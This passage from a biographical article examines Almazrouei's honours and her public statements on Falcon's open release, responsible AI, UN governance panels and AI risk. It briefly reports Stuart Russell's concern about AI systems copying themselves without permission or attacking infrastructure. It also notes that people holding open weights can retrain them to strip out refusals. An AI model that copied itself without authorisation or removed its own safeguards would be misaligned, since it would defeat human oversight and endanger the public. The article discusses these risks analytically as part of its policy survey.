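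It is less clear whether she won the Women in Tech award. Her biographies from 2024 onwards say she received it. Women in Tech's *Global Leadership* page for the Middle East and North Africa gives the TII titles she held in 2023, but does not state whether she won or was a nominee. The page features only her, which makes a win plausible, but it contains nothing about the judges or their criteria.

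For the other four entries, the sources are profiles that only name the honour. Economy Middle East is a business publication, so its list is an editorial selection. The profiles do not identify the organisers of the remaining three honours or explain how recipients were chosen, so these three entries are best treated as items on her own list of honours until an organiser's page confirms them.

In November 2026, the Dubai Women Establishment, a government body that supports women's careers, invited her to speak at the second session of its "First Emirati Woman" series, held at Dubai's Etihad Museum.

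The full TIME100 AI list for 2023, as printed by the Daily Tribune, does not include Almazrouei. Its Emirati entry is Omar Al Olama, as The National's *Omar Al Olama named on Time list of 100 most influential people* also reported.

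## Her public statements on open models, safety and responsible AI

Almazrouei's public remarks on AI policy are mostly short comments in press releases, newspaper interviews and conference appearances. Those on open models date mainly from 2023, when she was an executive at TII and Falcon was its newest product. From 2024 she spoke as head of her own company and as chair of the UN initiative, and focused more on development and international cooperation.

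### Why release the weights

The National interviewed her when TII released Falcon-40B in May 2023. In *Abu Dhabi's TII makes large language model Falcon open source*, Warner (2023) paraphrased her reasons for publishing the weights, which were that it promotes transparency and accountability and supports further research and innovation. Warner quoted Almazrouei directly as saying that the release "demonstrates Abu Dhabi's commitment to fostering collaboration across sectors".

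The research argument is the stronger of the two. Anyone who has the weights can run the model privately, study its inner workings and retrain it for a new task, whereas users of a closed model can do only what its owner allows. The gain in transparency is smaller, because weights do not show what data a model was trained on, and TII published only about an eighth of its web text. On accountability, outsiders with the weights can find faults, but nobody is required to fix them. Her point about innovation was also weaker when she made it, because TII's licence still required commercially successful users to pay royalties. TII dropped the royalties within a week.

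She also linked the open models to national prestige, saying in a 2023 press release published by CXO Insight Middle East that they and the RefinedWeb dataset showed "the profound scientific contributions of the UAE".

Faisal Al Bannai, secretary general of TII's parent council, gave the official reason in a Reuters story carried by The Express Tribune, saying, "We wanted to contribute to the community, to accelerate the use of AI." Almazrouei gave similar reasons, but both were speaking for the same organisation, so her launch statements are weak evidence of what she would have argued independently.

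She made her fullest case for openness on 12 September 2023 at CogX, a technology festival in London. *Humanity can only benefit if AI is open to all* (Davies, 2023) reports her argument that AI will bring the greatest benefit only if all developers have access to it and can feed their improvements back. The headline and this summary go further than her quoted words, which are that AI "should be accessible for everyone". A free chatbot with unpublished weights would meet that standard. TII's practice was also more restrictive than the headline, because Falcon-180B, released that month, came with limits on hosting.

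### Who gains from open models

In the May 2023 interview, Almazrouei told Warner that giving computing power to developers who cannot afford large computers could speed up data analysis and discoveries in energy, health care and sustainability. TII was inviting proposals for uses of Falcon at the time, and VentureOne, the council's commercial arm, promised free computing for the best ones.

The offer addressed a real obstacle, since a free download is of little use to a small laboratory that lacks the hardware to run the model, unless someone else pays for the computing or hosts it. At the usual two bytes per parameter, Falcon-40B's weights take up 80 gigabytes, all the memory of two of the chips TII trained it on, which leaves no room for processing text. Falcon-180B's weights need nine such chips.

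Her example at CogX was drug discovery, where she said AI could find a solution in a few days instead of three years. Davies does not name a drug or project behind this figure. The figure can apply only to the search for a promising compound, because trials in patients still take years. Closed models could also provide this benefit.

In 2024 she spoke more about countries and communities than about developers. ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Snapshot 2024* quotes her saying that AI "holds the promise of levelling the playing field". When ITU announced her as chair of the Impact Initiative that May, Gulf Today quoted her call for "responsible, inclusive, and sustainable applications of AI", which she tied to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 17 aims for 2030 on issues such as poverty, health and climate. Neither statement mentions open models.

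Her remark at an online press event before that summit is closer to her 2023 argument. "No single entity should hold the key to the vast potential of AI," she said, according to ITU's *Moving AI governance from principles to practice*. This could be a case for open weights. But she had just been speaking about partnerships between governments, companies and other groups, so she may have meant that decisions about AI should be shared, whether or not the models are.

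### Responsibility and Falcon's safety record

Almazrouei often calls for responsible AI but seldom names a specific risk. At CogX she said that "the most important thing is how we develop and deploy AI responsibly and ethically". She told developers to be sure that "your heart is committed to safeguarding the AI responsibility". This appeal to good intentions does not include a test that a model should pass before release or an example of a use that developers should refuse to support. Another speaker at the festival, Rana el Kaliouby of the Swedish company Smart Eye, was more concrete, saying that AI systems do not understand people's emotions and that many AI scientists ignore the problem.

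Falcon's documentation shows more clearly what responsibility meant in practice. The Falcon paper deals with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves alignment (the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests) to later work. A model that has only been pretrained will continue almost any text, including hateful or dangerous text.

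According to its model card, a short document on a model's uses and limits, Falcon carries the stereotypes and biases found on the web. The card also states that the team's check for toxic text does not cover social bias or harmfulness. A check for rudeness would miss a polite text that describes one nationality as criminal or explains how to hurt someone.

The team took some precautions, including its blocklist of web domains and the 180B licence's ban on certain harmful uses, and was candid about the gaps. But Apache 2.0, the licence for the two smaller models, has no rules on harmful use, so most of the work of making Falcon safe fell to the people who built products with it. Her advice at CogX was also addressed to people building "the solution". It would have been more useful to them if she had said what to check.

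### Rules and oversight

On 29 May 2024 Almazrouei moderated a panel at the UN's first AI Governance Day in Geneva, with officials from China, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland, the United States and the European Commission. Digital Watch's machine-generated transcript, *State of play of major global AI Governance processes* (2024), contains her clearest statement on regulation. After noting that several countries had founded AI safety institutes, she said each country should set up its own institute "or sandbox". A sandbox is a trial scheme in which companies or agencies test new technology under a regulator's supervision.

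It is less clear what she wanted these bodies to test. In the transcript, they test "AI frameworks" that suit a country's society and government work, which could mean AI systems or the rules that govern them. Safety institutes like the British and American ones mainly examine the most capable models for dangerous abilities, which is different from testing a tool for a government office.

She also pressed two panellists on results. She asked Juha Heikkilä of the European Commission how the EU would know whether its AI Act, a binding law, was achieving its goals. Heikkilä suggested counting the systems that pass the required checks, but said that the most important effect, greater trust in AI, was hard to measure. She asked Alan Davidson, a US assistant secretary of commerce, a similar question about the voluntary commitments and executive order that the US government then relied on. She did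 not say which approach she preferred, as moderators normally don't.

Davidson also said his office was leading a study of open model weights and of how open the most advanced models should be, the subject closest to Almazrouei's own work. She replied, "I can't agree more," and went on to the Sustainable Development Goals. Her agreement followed his closing appeal for international cooperation, so it is not evidence of her view on weights. The organisers had scheduled a separate panel on open and proprietary models that day, which may be why she did not pursue the point.

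According to the transcript, she then says that AI for good "should be our canvas". ITU's official report, *AI Governance Day*, has "compass" instead, which makes better sense.

### The Bletchley summit

The UK government held the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, mainly to discuss risks from the most advanced models. It invited Almazrouei to join the discussions, according to her World AI Cannes Festival profile. In Geneva, while asking South Korea's vice-minister Dohyun Kang a question, she said that she had contributed at the summit with colleagues and that they had "discussed many themes".

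The transcript is poor at this point. It has "TIC AI leaders" for her colleagues, which may be a garbled reference to TII or to tech leaders, and soon afterwards "Blitzkrieg" for Bletchley. The general sense is still clear, and she probably attended. Both pieces of evidence come from her or from a promotional biography, and neither records what she said there.

### Catastrophic risk and limits on releasing weights

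ITU's article on the online press event of May 2024 quotes Almazrouei only on partnership and on sharing AI's potential, although other speakers discussed extreme risks. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, accused private companies of playing "Russian roulette with the entire human race". He wanted developers to prove mathematically that their systems would never do certain things, such as copy themselves without permission or break into critical infrastructure. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with large-scale risks, listed dangers from military ones to people no longer being able to tell what is real.

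In these interviews, talks and press statements, she takes no position on catastrophic risk, on humans losing control of AI, or on whether some model weights are too dangerous to publish. She may have addressed these subjects elsewhere, including in the longer discussion that ITU condensed into a short article.

The last of them matters most for her record, because Falcon was an early and prominent open release. Supporters of open weights now stress independence as much as research. A government that runs a model on its own machines can keep its data in the country, and no foreign supplier can withdraw the service. At a UN meeting, a speaker from Germany's technology agency described open weights as essential for sovereignty, flexibility and trust, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *United Nations Open Source X AI Week* (2026). TII still makes a similar argument. "Openness is central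 to building AI that delivers national and global value," its executive Najwa Aaraj told Computer Weekly.

The main argument against release is that it cannot be undone. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can block users, add safeguards or withdraw the model. It can do none of this to copies that other people hold, and those people can retrain them to remove refusals. A licence that bans harmful use stops only people who obey it. Warner noted that in 2023 Google and OpenAI justified closed models partly by the danger of misinformation, but the argument against release is stronger for models that can do more serious harm.

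The best open models are now only months behind the best closed ones. This gives a country without a leading laboratory a strong reason to favour openness, since it can have nearly the best AI and decide for itself how to use it. It also means that a dangerous ability in a closed model could soon appear in an open one, which nobody can withdraw, although the delay may be longer in some fields.

The decision to release Falcon openly was fairly easy. Falcon-180B was roughly as capable as GPT-3.5, which the public could already use, so its release probably added little danger. Deciding whether to release the strongest models of late 2026 is much harder, and her statements from 2023 don't help with that decision.

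### Energy use

Almazrouei has worked on AI's energy use, but her published remarks contain little opinion about it. She co-wrote the study of Noor's carbon emissions and explained it to ITU. On 8 February 2024 she was due to speak at the World AI Cannes Festival on a panel about AI's environmental impact and how to reduce it. The festival's page lists the panel's title and time but none of her remarks. She called for "sustainable" AI that May in a statement about the UN goals, so she may not have meant electricity use.

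### Arabic and national capacity

Her most consistent theme is the UAE's place in AI. In 2022 she told Khaleej Times that Noor was one of her unit's "incredible milestones", achieved in a very short time, and that women had played "an equal and crucial role" in the unit's projects. She credited the country's leaders with treating women as men's equals in every field. The interview marked Emirati Women's Day, and she was directing a unit of a state institute, so she was unlikely to criticize official policy.

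Noor gave her a direct connection between national capacity and the Arabic language, which the 2023 Falcon models did not because their training text contained no Arabic. When she promoted those models, she spoke of Abu Dhabi as a research centre and of Emirati science. Her quoted remarks from the launch do not explain why a national project left out Arabic, the country's national language.

In her November 2026 talk in Dubai, reported by Emarat Al Youm, she said the UAE had become a strong presence in international debates on AI. She advised young Emirati women to keep learning, develop their skills, connect their ambitions to national goals and leave something of value to society and future generations.
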